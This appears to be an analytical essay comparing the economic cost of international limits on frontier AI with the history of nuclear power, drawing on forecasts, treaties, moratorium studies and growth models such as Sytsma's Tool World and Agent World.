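The imports that reduce AI's contribution to American growth add to other countries' exports. AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, cited by Axios. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) identifies Taiwan and Mexico as the main beneficiaries of American demand for data-centre hardware and reports recent increases for Malaysia and South Korea.

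Taiwan's trade surplus has reached 24% of its GDP, according to Ip. That figure covers all products, and Taiwanese firms import much of their machinery, so it does not measure AI's share of Taiwan's output. But Taiwan depends on AI hardware far more directly than the United States does. If American companies stopped building data centres, much of the lost production would be in Taiwan's factories.

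South Korea is in a similar position because of memory chips. Soto and colleagues note that two Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory and most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. The Korean stock index, in which both companies weigh heavily, had risen 78% in 2026 by the time of Ip's column. South Korea relies heavily on AI as a supplier and also on nuclear power as a user, since it gets almost a third of its electricity from reactors.

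None of these growth estimates covers China, though any serious limit on AI would need China's agreement. Nuclear power supplies a small share of China's electricity, but the industry is growing fast. Nine of the eleven reactors that began construction worldwide in 2025 are there. Chinese AI is harder to measure. Carollo and colleagues note that Chinese developers have produced many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs such a model on its own computers pays the developer nothing, so sales figures would understate how much the Chinese economy uses AI.

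### What kind of "central" the figures support

AI is central to American investment and share prices, and to the export industries of Taiwan and South Korea. But these economies do not yet depend on AI as France depends on nuclear power, without which most French electric trains and factories would stop. Most American firms could keep operating if AI disappeared tomorrow, although their shareholders might lose a lot of money.

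The evidence therefore supports the second premise well as a claim about investment, but only weakly as a claim about present dependence. Its defenders can reply that the premise also covers what AI "soon will be", and that companies would hardly invest on this scale without expecting large returns. The investment is evidence of what companies believe, but they may be wrong, as enthusiasts for atomic power were after 1945. Governments also act on expectations, however. A government that expects AI to transform its economy may refuse a limit long before that happens, while one that expects a bust may think it would lose little by accepting the same limit.

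## What atomic power was expected to bring after 1945

Governments act on what they expect a technology to be worth. Nobody knew in 1946 or 1968 how large the nuclear power industry would become, so its modest size in the 1980s can't explain the choices governments made in those years. If officials expected atomic energy to transform their economies, they were considering a much bigger sacrifice than the later figures suggest. Many officials and journalists did expect this, although the economists who studied the costs were more cautious.

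### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known forecast came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons and promoted civilian reactors. In September 1954 he told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great famines, effortless travel over and under the seas, and far longer lives.

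In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds little support for the argument, often made by supporters of nuclear power, that Strauss meant fusion rather than fission. Fusion joins light atoms, while fission splits heavy ones and drives every existing power reactor. Strauss championed the Atomic Energy Commission's secret fusion programme at the time, so he might have been hinting at it. But his papers contain no evidence that he had fusion in mind, and his staff's suggestions for the speech dealt with reactors and other current business. A few days later, radio interviewers asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors, and he repeated the prediction and said that the day might be "close at hand". When he disclosed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range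 prospect.

Strauss told the science writers that the prediction was his own and that a serious government body ought not to make predictions. The president of the utility Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the phrase "a myth" because fuel accounted for so little of a customer's bill, and the trade magazine Electrical World called it a "delusion". James Ramey, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, later said that nobody had taken it very seriously, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thinks he was probably right. But William Laurence, the science reporter of the New York Times, featured the phrase in articles and a book. He expected that within a decade nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete with it.

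Other forecasters also expected a revolution, but a slower one. In the same month as Strauss's speech, the Economist columnist Lynceus wrote in *Into the Atom Age* that atomic power was one of the great turning points in economic history. He admitted that Britain's first nuclear power stations would be expensive and uneconomic, but he expected large-scale construction from about 1965 and a "really large take-over" from coal and oil by the 1990s. Because a power station would need so little uranium, industry would no longer have to settle near coal, and old industrial regions such as the Rhine basin and Pittsburgh would lose their main advantage. He doubted that anyone would drive an atomic car, because the shielding would be too heavy.

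Reactors supplied about a quarter of Britain's electricity in the late 1990s, so Lynceus was partly right about the scale. But coal and gas supplied most of the rest, and cheap uranium did not change where industry was located.

### Why economists expected less

*Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power* (1947), a paper in the American Economic Review, pointed out that a reactor produces heat, and that its first important use would probably be to generate electricity. Atomic energy would then compete with coal to boil water in power stations, but the generators and power lines would cost as much as before.

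The fullest early study was *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (Schurr and Marschak, 1950), from the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. It compared the cost of atomic and conventional power, then examined how a change in energy costs would affect home heating and particular industries, including aluminium, chlorine, fertiliser, cement, bricks, glass, steel and railways. Finally, it considered the effect on whole economies, including poor countries that wanted to industrialise.

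The comparison has to be made industry by industry because cheap power helps some producers far more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that electricity makes up 20% of the cost of making aluminium and 2% of the cost of making bricks. If atomic power cut the price of electricity by a quarter, aluminium would cost 5% less to make and bricks only 0.5% less. Location also matters, since a reactor offers little to a factory beside a coal mine but may help one that has to bring its coal from far away.

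*Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), a summary of the Cowles study in the Harvard Business Review, reported that capital charges were a significant part of the cost of atomic power, whereas the uranium or thorium was not. Capital charges are what an owner pays each year for having built the plant, mainly interest and depreciation. The study also expected the cost of atomic electricity to stay stable over the life of a plant. Once the plant was built, a rise in fuel prices would add little to its costs. Most of the money went on the building and machinery, which undercut the popular argument that atomic power would be cheap because it needed so little fuel.

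Tybout (1957) estimated how much uranium would add to the cost of electricity in *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*, written for a study published by the US Congress. A pound of uranium metal cost $18.10 and contained the equivalent of about 9.7 million kilowatt-hours of heat. Tybout assumed that a power station would turn 30% of the heat into electricity, and that reprocessing would eventually make a third of the material usable. The pound would then yield roughly 970,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the metal would cost 0.0187 mills per kilowatt-hour, a mill being a tenth of a cent. He expected atomic electricity to cost between 7 and 10 mills per kilowatt-hour in total. The metal would therefore account for less than 0.3% of the total, not counting the extra cost of enriching it and making it into fuel rods.

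Americans spent 3.5% of GDP on electricity in the mid-1980s, so electricity too cheap to meter would have saved them at most roughly that much. That would have been a large gain, but not a transformation of society. This estimate leaves out the new uses people would have invented for free electricity, which could have been worth much more. Any estimate based on existing uses has this weakness, including estimates of what AI will save in existing jobs.

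Tybout thought atomic power would eventually match the cost of conventional power, and he valued it mainly because he expected coal, oil and gas to become scarcer and more expensive. He cited estimates that Belgium could raise its coal output to only 1.22 times its consumption at the time and Britain to 1.32 times, while Western Europe's energy demand would grow by half or more by 1975. For a government that expected this, giving up atomic power could mean giving up future growth, even if reactors never produced cheap electricity. The sober estimates therefore don't show that governments expected to lose little by giving it up.

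Forecasts could also be too cautious. Around 1960, while finishing a longer study of American energy, Schurr thought nuclear electricity was unlikely to be economic on a large scale in the United States by 1975, according to Resources' *The Hazardous Crystal Ball*. He added that the record of past forecasts was a reason not to be dogmatic. By 1975 reactors were generating about 9% of the country's electricity. That share does not show that they were economic, and many of the plants utilities had on order by then would cost several times what the utilities expected.

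### The forecasts that utilities acted on

The most consequential errors came after Strauss's speech, when American utilities began buying reactors in large numbers. From late 1962 to mid-1966, manufacturers sold 13 plants under "turnkey" contracts, which set a fixed price for a complete power station. Later estimates suggest that the manufacturers absorbed about half the real cost to win the market. But utilities and officials took the low prices as proof that nuclear power had become competitive, and utilities ordered 72 reactors between 1963 and 1969.

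Each round of cost forecasts was higher than the last but still far too low. The table gives typical estimates for new plants in 1979 dollars.

| When forecasters made the estimate | Construction cost per kilowatt | Cost of electricity per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–68 | $290 | 9 mills |
| 1969–72 | $370 | 11 mills |
| 1973–74 | $680 | 21 mills |
| Early 1980s, for plants nearing completion | $2,225 | 61 mills |

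Tybout's range of 7 to 10 mills is about 18 to 26 mills at 1979 consumer prices. His 1957 estimate was two to three times as high as the forecasts of the mid-1960s, and closer to the eventual cost. Optimism about nuclear power had grown as sales began, before the buyers had any experience running large plants.

Most of these forecasts came from manufacturers and from the Atomic Energy Commission, whose job included promoting the technology. The forecasters assumed that builders would get steadily better at a standard task, but the task kept changing as plants got larger and safety requirements rose. They also expected reactors to run at 75–80% of full output. By mid-1980 the largest American plants had averaged 54%, which spread construction costs over much less electricity.

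Like the cost forecasts, the forecasts of reactor numbers were wrong. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had 104. The Commission also hoped for breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume by turning the common isotope uranium-238 into plutonium. Its *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1969) promised "virtually unlimited energy" once utilities adopted them. Congress stopped funding the country's demonstration breeder in 1983, and no American utility runs a breeder reactor today.

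Governments still officially had high hopes for atomic power when they negotiated and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the late 1960s, so disappointment with the technology was not why the states that joined gave up access to weapons.

### International ownership and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's choice for the task, presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. The plan followed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in giving an international authority ownership or control of dangerous atomic activities. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no great power would be able to veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

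Tybout called the hope of commercial uses the "cornerstone" of the American proposals. If atomic energy had been useful only for bombs, governments could have proposed to ban it, and inspectors could have treated any reactor or enrichment plant as a violation. But the Americans also wanted the electricity, so they needed somebody to run plants that could also supply a weapons programme, and they did not trust national governments to do it. The expected benefits therefore led them to propose international ownership of what might have become a major industry, which was more drastic than a ban.

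The same hopes gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse. Its representatives complained that the authority would interfere in member states' economies, and expected the United States and its allies to hold a majority on it. If Soviet factories had come to rely on atomic power, a hostile authority could have harmed them by refusing to build power plants or supply fuel.

This was probably a secondary reason. The Soviet government wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons before agreeing on controls, which would have ended the American monopoly at once. It was also developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a study that Hatz reviews, attribute the plan's failure to the emerging Cold War, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States. None of these depended on how much electricity reactors would produce. In December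 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they could not take effect without Soviet consent.

After the plan failed, the United States gave weapons priority and, Tybout writes, postponed commercial power to meet the need for atomic arms. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Power Reactor Technology, 1950-1953 (Part 1)*, private firms suggested plants that would sell electricity to the public and plutonium to the Atomic Energy Commission for weapons. By the summer of 1951, four groups had agreed to study such plants at their own expense. Later in the decade, the Commission promised to buy the plutonium that commercial reactors produced, at prices that served as a temporary subsidy. The early American nuclear industry therefore looked to the arms programme as a customer, and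 it was later policy that separated civilian from military work.

### From Atoms for Peace to Article IV

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency. The agency would use it in medicine, farming and especially electricity generation in countries short of power. Unlike Baruch, who had wanted to keep dangerous plants out of national hands, Eisenhower wanted to spread the benefits of atomic energy, and he hoped that each contribution would also reduce the stock available for bombs.

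The store of donated material never amounted to much, because supplier states preferred to deal directly with their customers. But the offer established the exchange that later controls relied on. A country received nuclear technology and in return promised to use it peacefully, usually under inspection. The promise of abundant electricity made this attractive to governments that had no reactors and little prospect of building their own. Eisenhower also had Cold War motives. He wanted the United States to be known for something other than its growing arsenal, and he might well have made the offer even if his advisers had expected reactors to remain expensive.

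The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned the exchange into a legal obligation. Article IV recognises members' "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep their promise not to build weapons. It also commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. A separate article commits all members to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament.

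Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have long argued over whether it covers them. Iran reads it as a right to enrich uranium. The United States has at times replied that the treaty protects nuclear energy in general without guaranteeing every country each step of the fuel cycle. The negotiators could leave this open in 1968 because few countries without the bomb could then enrich uranium on a large scale, but the omission left the treaty vague about the technology that matters most for weapons.

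It is hard to establish how far Article IV persuaded states to join the treaty. Many members relied on an American or Soviet alliance for their security and would have come under pressure to join anyway. Others could not realistically have built a bomb, so they gave up little. The article probably mattered most to industrial countries such as West Germany, Italy and Japan, which could have built weapons and also expected to build and export reactors. A treaty that shut them out of nuclear power would have deprived them of what they expected to be a major industry. Article IV removed that obstacle to joining.

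A state that complied with the treaty gave up the bomb but could keep all its reactors, whether it expected to have ten or 1,000. The bomb's value depended on the state's enemies and allies, so how much it lost by complying did not depend much on whether forecasts of nuclear power were right.

### Two readings for AI

This history can encourage people who favour strict limits on AI, because governments considered international ownership of a whole technology despite their great expectations for it. Hatz dates serious discussion of the idea from 1944 to 1951, beginning with the physicist Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt before anyone had tested a bomb.

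Governments discussed international ownership of atomic energy but did not accept it, and their reasons for discussing it may not apply to AI. Two cities had been destroyed, a world war had just ended, and the United States could offer to share a monopoly that it expected to lose within years. The American plan also promised to deliver the benefits of atomic power through an international authority, rather than asking states to forgo them. The plan is therefore better evidence that governments will discuss sharing a valuable technology than that they will discuss giving it up.

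The same reading holds that hopes for AI may prove inflated, as the hopes for atomic power did. The nuclear record is a good reason to distrust forecasts from companies and agencies selling the technology, and low introductory prices are poor evidence of long-run costs. The record is a weaker basis for predicting that AI will disappoint. Reactors disappointed because they became more expensive to build and ran less often than their buyers had assumed, whereas the cost of running an AI model of a given ability has been falling. AI could still disappoint for a different reason, for example if firms find little profitable use for better models. Inflated hopes can also last long enough to obstruct an agreement, since the reactor forecasts of the 1960s took a decade or more to collapse.

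On the opposing view, timing is the decisive difference. When Baruch spoke in 1946, no reactor sold electricity. The first to supply a public grid, a small Soviet plant, started in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger station in 1956. A strict limit in 1946 would have disappointed people's hopes without taking away a service they used or a business they owned. AI already has paying customers and heavy investment, so a limit would hurt people who know what they would lose and have the means to resist.

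This is plausible, since people usually fight harder to keep something than to obtain it, but timing alone cannot explain the nuclear outcome. The Baruch Plan failed when the industry was only a hope, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded after utilities had ordered dozens of reactors. A better explanation is that the Baruch Plan would have taken whole activities out of national control, while the treaty let states and companies carry on with almost everything they were already doing. The superpowers' shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb also helped. Existing revenue would therefore be a serious obstacle to an AI limit that shut down current services, but much less of one to a limit that spared them.

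Governments can also use unrealised benefits in diplomacy in a way they cannot use existing revenue, by offering a share to countries that have none yet. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), a proposal that Hatz reviews, tries to repeat Eisenhower's offer. Participating states would regulate their most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies of essential inputs such as chips to states that stayed out. The offer would be most valuable to countries that cannot get good AI any other way. Countries that can already download a capable model for free have less reason to accept a limit in return for access, so members would have to offer them something scarcer, such as chips or the newest models. Hatz also notes critics' long-standing complaint about the nuclear regime, that a club of advanced states can make the gap between its members and everyone else permanent.

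## What it would cost to limit nuclear power or frontier AI

For a limit on frontier AI, the cost of compliance (what a state gives up, net of the best substitute) has four parts:

- Investment not made: companies build fewer data centres, so builders and equipment makers lose work.
- Growth delayed: better models, and the extra output they would bring, arrive later.
- Financial wealth lost: shares in AI companies and their suppliers fall, and the people who own them spend less.
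- Advantage ceded: a rival that ignores the limit pulls ahead.

Adding these losses together would count some of them twice. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so a fall in Nvidia's shares would already include part of the loss from unbuilt data centres. If rivals accept the same limit and keep to it, they also gain no advantage.

### The price of an American reactor moratorium

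In the 1970s, opponents of nuclear power in the United States proposed everything from a pause in construction to complete abandonment, and several research groups estimated what a halt would cost. The Institute for Energy Analysis' *Economic and environmental implications of a U. S. nuclear moratorium, 1985–2010* (Whittle, Allen and colleagues, 1976) assumed that utilities would start no new reactors after 1980 but would keep running those in service by 1985. In its main case, utilities would burn coal instead. If demand for electricity grew slowly, power stations in 2000 would use more than three times as much coal as they would without the moratorium.

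By 2010 the moratorium would add $314 billion to the cost of electricity if demand grew slowly and $420 billion if it grew quickly, in 1975 dollars. That is about 0.4% to 0.5% of the total output Whittle and colleagues expected from the American economy between 1985 and 2010. The estimate depended heavily on fuel prices. In the slow-growth case, it fell to $208 billion if uranium prices rose faster than coal prices and reached $554 billion if coal prices rose faster. The researchers put the upper limit, across all their assumptions, at 1% of output.

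The figures are low because the moratorium would have removed only one way of making electricity. Its cost would have been the difference in price between coal power and nuclear power. If the prices of both fuels rose 2% a year after inflation, coal power would cost 17% more than nuclear power, or 24% more from plants with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. Customers would pay this extra only on the electricity that the missing reactors would have supplied, and utilities would have years to prepare.

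Regional effects differed widely from the national average. New England, which had no cheap fossil fuel nearby, would suffer severely, while the northern Plains would hardly be affected. The nuclear industry would lose about 50,000 jobs, while coal mines would need about 113,000 more miners by 2000 in the fast-growth case. The dollar figures left out air pollution, carbon dioxide and the toll of mining accidents, which would roughly double.

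In *The economic costs of a nuclear moratorium*, Kopelman and Nesbitt (1977) evaluated the cost with a model of competition between fuels, also under two forecasts of demand. Behling, Marcuse and colleagues contributed to a series in which different modelling groups studied a halt to reactor construction. Of these, the Oak Ridge estimate has a particular claim to credibility because its co-author Alvin Weinberg, who directed the institute, was one of the country's best-known champions of nuclear power and had no motive to understate the cost of doing without it.

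The United States built less nuclear power than the moratorium would have allowed. In 1976 planners expected about 175 gigawatts of reactors by 1985, and the moratorium would have frozen capacity near that level. The 104 reactors running in 2000 had a little under 100 gigawatts. The economy grew anyway. That fits the low estimates but does not confirm them, because the reactors that utilities cancelled would have cost several times what the forecasters assumed, so giving them up was a smaller loss than it looked in 1976.

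### The elephant and the rabbit

In 1977 the economists William Hogan and Alan Manne used a fable to explain why losing some energy might do little harm to an economy. A stew made from one elephant and one rabbit tastes of elephant. They compared energy to the rabbit because it made up only about a twentieth of the value of economic output, so a modest change in its supply should hardly alter the total.

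The reasoning holds for small changes. If energy accounts for 5% of costs, losing a tenth of it costs about 0.5% of output. For large changes, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms can replace energy with machinery, labour or better insulation. A standard formula for output *Y* is

*Y* = [0.05 *E*^ρ + 0.95]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where *E* is energy as a fraction of its original level, σ is the elasticity and everything else stays constant. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *E*^0.05.

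| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if energy falls by 10% | Output lost if energy falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 31% |

Physical scientists have long objected to measuring the importance of energy by its share of GDP. Econbrowser's *Energy theory of value* (2005) presents both sides of the dispute, including Stuart Staniford's point that nearly every economically significant action involves applying a force to something. *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth* (Stern, 2010) offers a way to reconcile the two sides, using a model in which energy constrains growth strongly when it is scarce and much less when it is abundant. *Macroeconomic consistency issues in E3 modeling* (Ghersi and Hourcade, 2006) found that conventional formulas relating energy to output can seriously misjudge the cost of large changes.

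A reactor moratorium was a small change by this standard because coal would have kept the total energy supply nearly constant. Limiting AI would also be a small change while most firms can still return to older methods. Once firms had reorganised around AI, they would be in the bottom rows of the table, and AI's small share of their spending would be a poor guide to the cost of losing it.

### Data centres that nobody builds

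Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at Capital Economics, estimated that a 10% annual drop in AI spending from current levels would take around 0.1% off US GDP growth, CBS News reports. She was considering a possible downturn in 2028, but a limit that cut spending by the same amount would hurt builders and suppliers in much the same way.

The figure is consistent with US spending and imports, though it seems small. Investment in data centres and their equipment is about 2.5% of GDP, so a 10% drop would cut spending by 0.25% of GDP. If 60% of that money would have gone abroad, American output would fall by 0.1%. Manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the remaining loss.

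By the same reasoning, halving AI investment would cost the United States about 0.5% of GDP. Furman's simulation, which covers about the same amount of spending, gives 0.3%, partly because he assumes that imports make up a larger share of that spending. Either loss would slow the economy noticeably but fall well short of a recession.

A cap on training runs might cut investment by much less than half. The investment firm Invesco attributes demand for computing mainly to the improvement of models and their adoption by customers. A cap would directly affect the improvement of models, while customers' demand for existing models could keep growing, especially if those models became cheaper to run. But companies also build data centres because they expect later models to earn much more than current ones, and a cap that lasted for years would undermine that expectation.

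### Share prices and the calls for a slowdown

A fall in share prices could do more damage than the lost construction work. Stephen Brown, also of Capital Economics, told CBS News that rising share prices boost GDP by roughly 0.5%, and that a 20% fall in the S&P 500 would turn this into a drag of 0.5%, a swing of 1% of GDP. That is about ten times the effect of a 10% fall in AI spending. He expected a sharp slowdown, not a recession.

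Shareholders lose more than the country does, though. If a limit prevents an AI company from charging high prices for a better model, its owners lose profits, but some of that money stays with its customers. The country loses the better model and any output lost when shareholders cut their spending. A central bank can reduce the loss of output by lowering interest rates, if inflation is low enough.

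Events in September 2026 suggest how investors might react to limits on frontier AI. On Saturday 12 September the head of Anthropic called for slower development of the most advanced models, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him. An index of American semiconductor companies had doubled earlier in the year, but in the days after his call it stood 19% below its peak of 22 June. According to a Bloomberg article published by NDTV, the debate "helped snuff out a tentative rebound" in the index.

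These figures cannot show how much of the fall the calls caused. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had already lost 11% between 2 June and 29 July. The yield on ten-year American government bonds had recently passed 5% for the first time since 2007, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive. Investors were also worried about cheaper Chinese models and about whether the spending would ever pay off. Two weeks before the calls, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo wrote that the Nasdaq 100 could fall by as much as half if the spending did not pay off. Some of the wealth that a limit would destroy may therefore be lost even without a limit.

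Even a fall that clearly resulted from the calls would be hard to interpret. If an actual slowdown would reduce the value of AI companies by 20%, and investors think it has a one-in-ten chance of happening, share prices should fall by only about 2%. Investors had reason to think a slowdown unlikely, since President Trump criticised the proposal and the Chinese government rejected it.

Invesco expected the episode to pass quickly and compared it to earlier scares over Chinese models. It noted that Anthropic still planned to spend nearly $520 billion on infrastructure, and it saw signs of healthy demand in the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 chips. It worried most that a lasting slowdown would leave companies with more computing capacity than they could use, which would end the investment boom. Invesco sells investments, so it has an interest in calming investors, but its evidence about spending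 plans is easy to check.

### What a year's delay costs

The larger economic argument against a limit is that it would delay the growth AI is supposed to bring. Suppose that AI adds *g* percentage points to annual growth, and that a limit delays that extra growth by one year. An economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, would then produce $30 trillion × *g*/100 less each year. That is about $150 billion a year if AI adds 0.5 points to growth, and $1.5 trillion a year if it adds 5 points.

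Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ by far more than a factor of ten. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2% over ten years, with people who consider growth above 30% a year plausible. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two 2023 forecasts between these extremes: an extra 1.5 percentage points a year from Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, and an extra 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. A more recent model in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimates a gain of 3.8 points from the most autonomous kind of AI.

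| Growth AI adds each year | Basis | Yearly cost of being one year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 points | Acemoglu | Under $60 billion |
| 0.5 points | Example | $150 billion |
| 1.5 points | Briggs and Kodnani | $450 billion |
| 2.8 points | Baily and colleagues | $840 billion |
| 3.8 points | Sytsma | $1.1 trillion |
| 5 points | Example | $1.5 trillion |
| 28 points | Growth of 30% a year, against 2% without AI | $8.4 trillion |

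The costs in the table recur every year until the economy catches up. If it stays a year behind for a decade, the total is at least ten times the one-year cost. The losses end sooner if the limit ends and developers catch up quickly, for instance because safety researchers and chip makers kept working. The calculation is also based on a delay that stops all AI-driven growth for a year. If a limit lets firms keep adopting existing models, the economy loses only the growth that depends on new ones.

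Two governments could disagree completely about the cost of the same treaty because they made different assumptions about growth. A government that accepted Acemoglu's estimate would expect the treaty to cost about as much as the reactor moratorium, or about 0.2% of output. One that predicted 30% growth would expect to give up more than a quarter of a year's output for each year the lag lasted. The second government would also have more reason to worry about what such powerful AI might do, so a high estimate of a limit's cost usually comes with a high estimate of its benefits.

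### A model of tools and agents

Sytsma's study for the research organisation RAND is the most detailed estimate of what a lasting limit would cost. He compares two imaginary futures from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace people entirely, and firms can make more of them by buying more chips. Tool World resembles a permanent ban on autonomous AI.

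The model follows a common theory of growth in which researchers produce ideas, ideas raise productivity, and each new idea is harder to find than the last. The number of human researchers can increase only so fast, which limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing a new combination of uncertain assumptions each time.

Without AI, the economy grows by 1.8% a year. It grows by an average of 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The average is higher than most results because a few runs produce explosive growth. The median gap between the two worlds is 2.6 percentage points, compared with an average gap of 3.8. Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs.

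The results depend most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing can support. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of 1,000 and calls his assumptions about it "highly speculative" because no direct evidence exists. He also assumes that the agents are safe, that displaced workers move smoothly into other activities, and that AI can do any job a person can. These assumptions all raise the estimate, which he describes as an upper bound. He does not model energy shortages, although some of his runs contain thousands of times more AI agents than people.

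He also estimates the value of reaching Agent World a year earlier, with a median of 60% of a year's GDP and 90% of results between 20% and 380%. This estimate is much larger than the $1.1 trillion in the table above because it adds up the gains of every year to 2045, discounted at 8% a year. It also somewhat overstates what AI contributes, because Sytsma moves the whole economy one year ahead, including the ordinary growth that would happen without AI. By the same formula, growth of 1.8% a year is worth roughly 15–20% of GDP, which accounts for most or all of his lowest figures.

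### Weighing growth against catastrophe

If unrestricted AI might cause a disaster, the growth lost to a limit has to be weighed against the safety gained. Sytsma estimates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for its slower growth, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Counting growth after 2045 raises this to between 2.4 and 7.7 times. He considers the smaller range a fairly low bar for avoiding human extinction.

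His figures imply a rough break-even point. At a discount rate of 8% and growth of 1.8%, the present value of all future output is about 16 times current annual GDP. If a one-year delay costs 60% of a year's GDP, it breaks even when it lowers the chance of losing all future output by nearly 4 percentage points. This calculation values people's lives only by what they produce, so the true threshold is probably lower.

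Stanford economist Charles Jones examined the trade-off more generally in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI brings rapid growth but also a yearly risk of extinction, and people must decide how long to let it run. Their choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as they get richer. To see why, consider a simple version in which people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption and face a single gamble that either makes them richer or kills everyone.

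If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people would accept a risk of up to 18% for incomes 3.6 times as high and 40% for incomes 55 times as high. If each doubling adds only a quarter as much as the one before, they would accept up to 7% for the smaller gain and 8% for the larger. These people would accept little extra risk for the larger gain because they are already well off and mainly want to stay alive. Jones finds that they would accept much more risk if AI were also expected to cure diseases and lengthen their lives, because they could then gain years of life as well as lose them.

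The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached different conclusions about timing depending on whose interests he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. On that view, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies an enormous delay. In a 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence, he considered only people alive today, all of whom will eventually die unless medicine improves radically. For them, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth taking. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

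Sytsma also cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that adopting a risky technology gradually can be best because society learns about the dangers as it goes. Their result favours limits that governments can loosen later. All these models treat humanity, or a single economy, as one decision-maker, but a government deciding whether to accept a limit also has to consider what its rivals will do.

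### Falling behind a rival

A state that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals each year. If a rival grows 0.5 percentage points faster for ten years, its economy gains about 5% relative to the state's own, and if it grows 5 points faster, it gains about 60%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives an extreme case in which one country's economy grows by 150% a year and another's by 100%. Within a decade, the first would grow nine times as large as the second and "could easily crush its rival". The size of the feared loss therefore depends on the same uncertain growth forecasts as the cost of delay.

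Military power might shift sooner than these figures imply, because a small lead in AI could be decisive in cyberwarfare even if it did little for GDP. But a country that stops developing models can still buy access to foreign ones, much as most countries with reactors buy their fuel. Sytsma's model leaves out trade and conflict, so his estimates do not show how much of the lost growth imports would replace.

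Whittle and colleagues described a similar problem with reactors. They thought an American moratorium would do little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons unless the rest of the world also abandoned nuclear power, because other countries could carry on without the United States. American reactor makers would come under strong pressure to move production abroad. The country would bear the cost of the limit but gain little of the intended security.

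An agreement that binds every major power avoids this, but it can still favor the country that is behind, because it makes the leader give up its lead and accept a tie. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should tighten controls on chips and secure a commanding lead over China by 2028, so as to avoid a neck-and-neck race. A government that accepted this reasoning would see the lost lead as a major drawback of any joint limit, even if China complied fully. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the controls it recommends.

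### Plan A and limits that spare existing models

Most of the cost of a limit comes from the growth it blocks, so a well-designed limit could be much cheaper than a general halt. The best-known attempt at such a design is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters. It is a detailed story about what governments ought to do, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready.

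Under the plan, the two countries move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. They set a ceiling on the capabilities of new models and raise it together. Companies continue to train and sell models below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matches the best human experts, the two governments stop raising the ceiling and use that AI to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

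Plan A, which supporters often present as proof that a pause need not reduce growth much, lets AI improve enormously before the long pause. The plan's growth comes from those improvements, and today's models play little part in it. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year under the plan, while only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. A column in Semafor argues separately that even if frontier development stopped today, existing models could support years of innovation and growth, as long as companies built enough data centres to run them.

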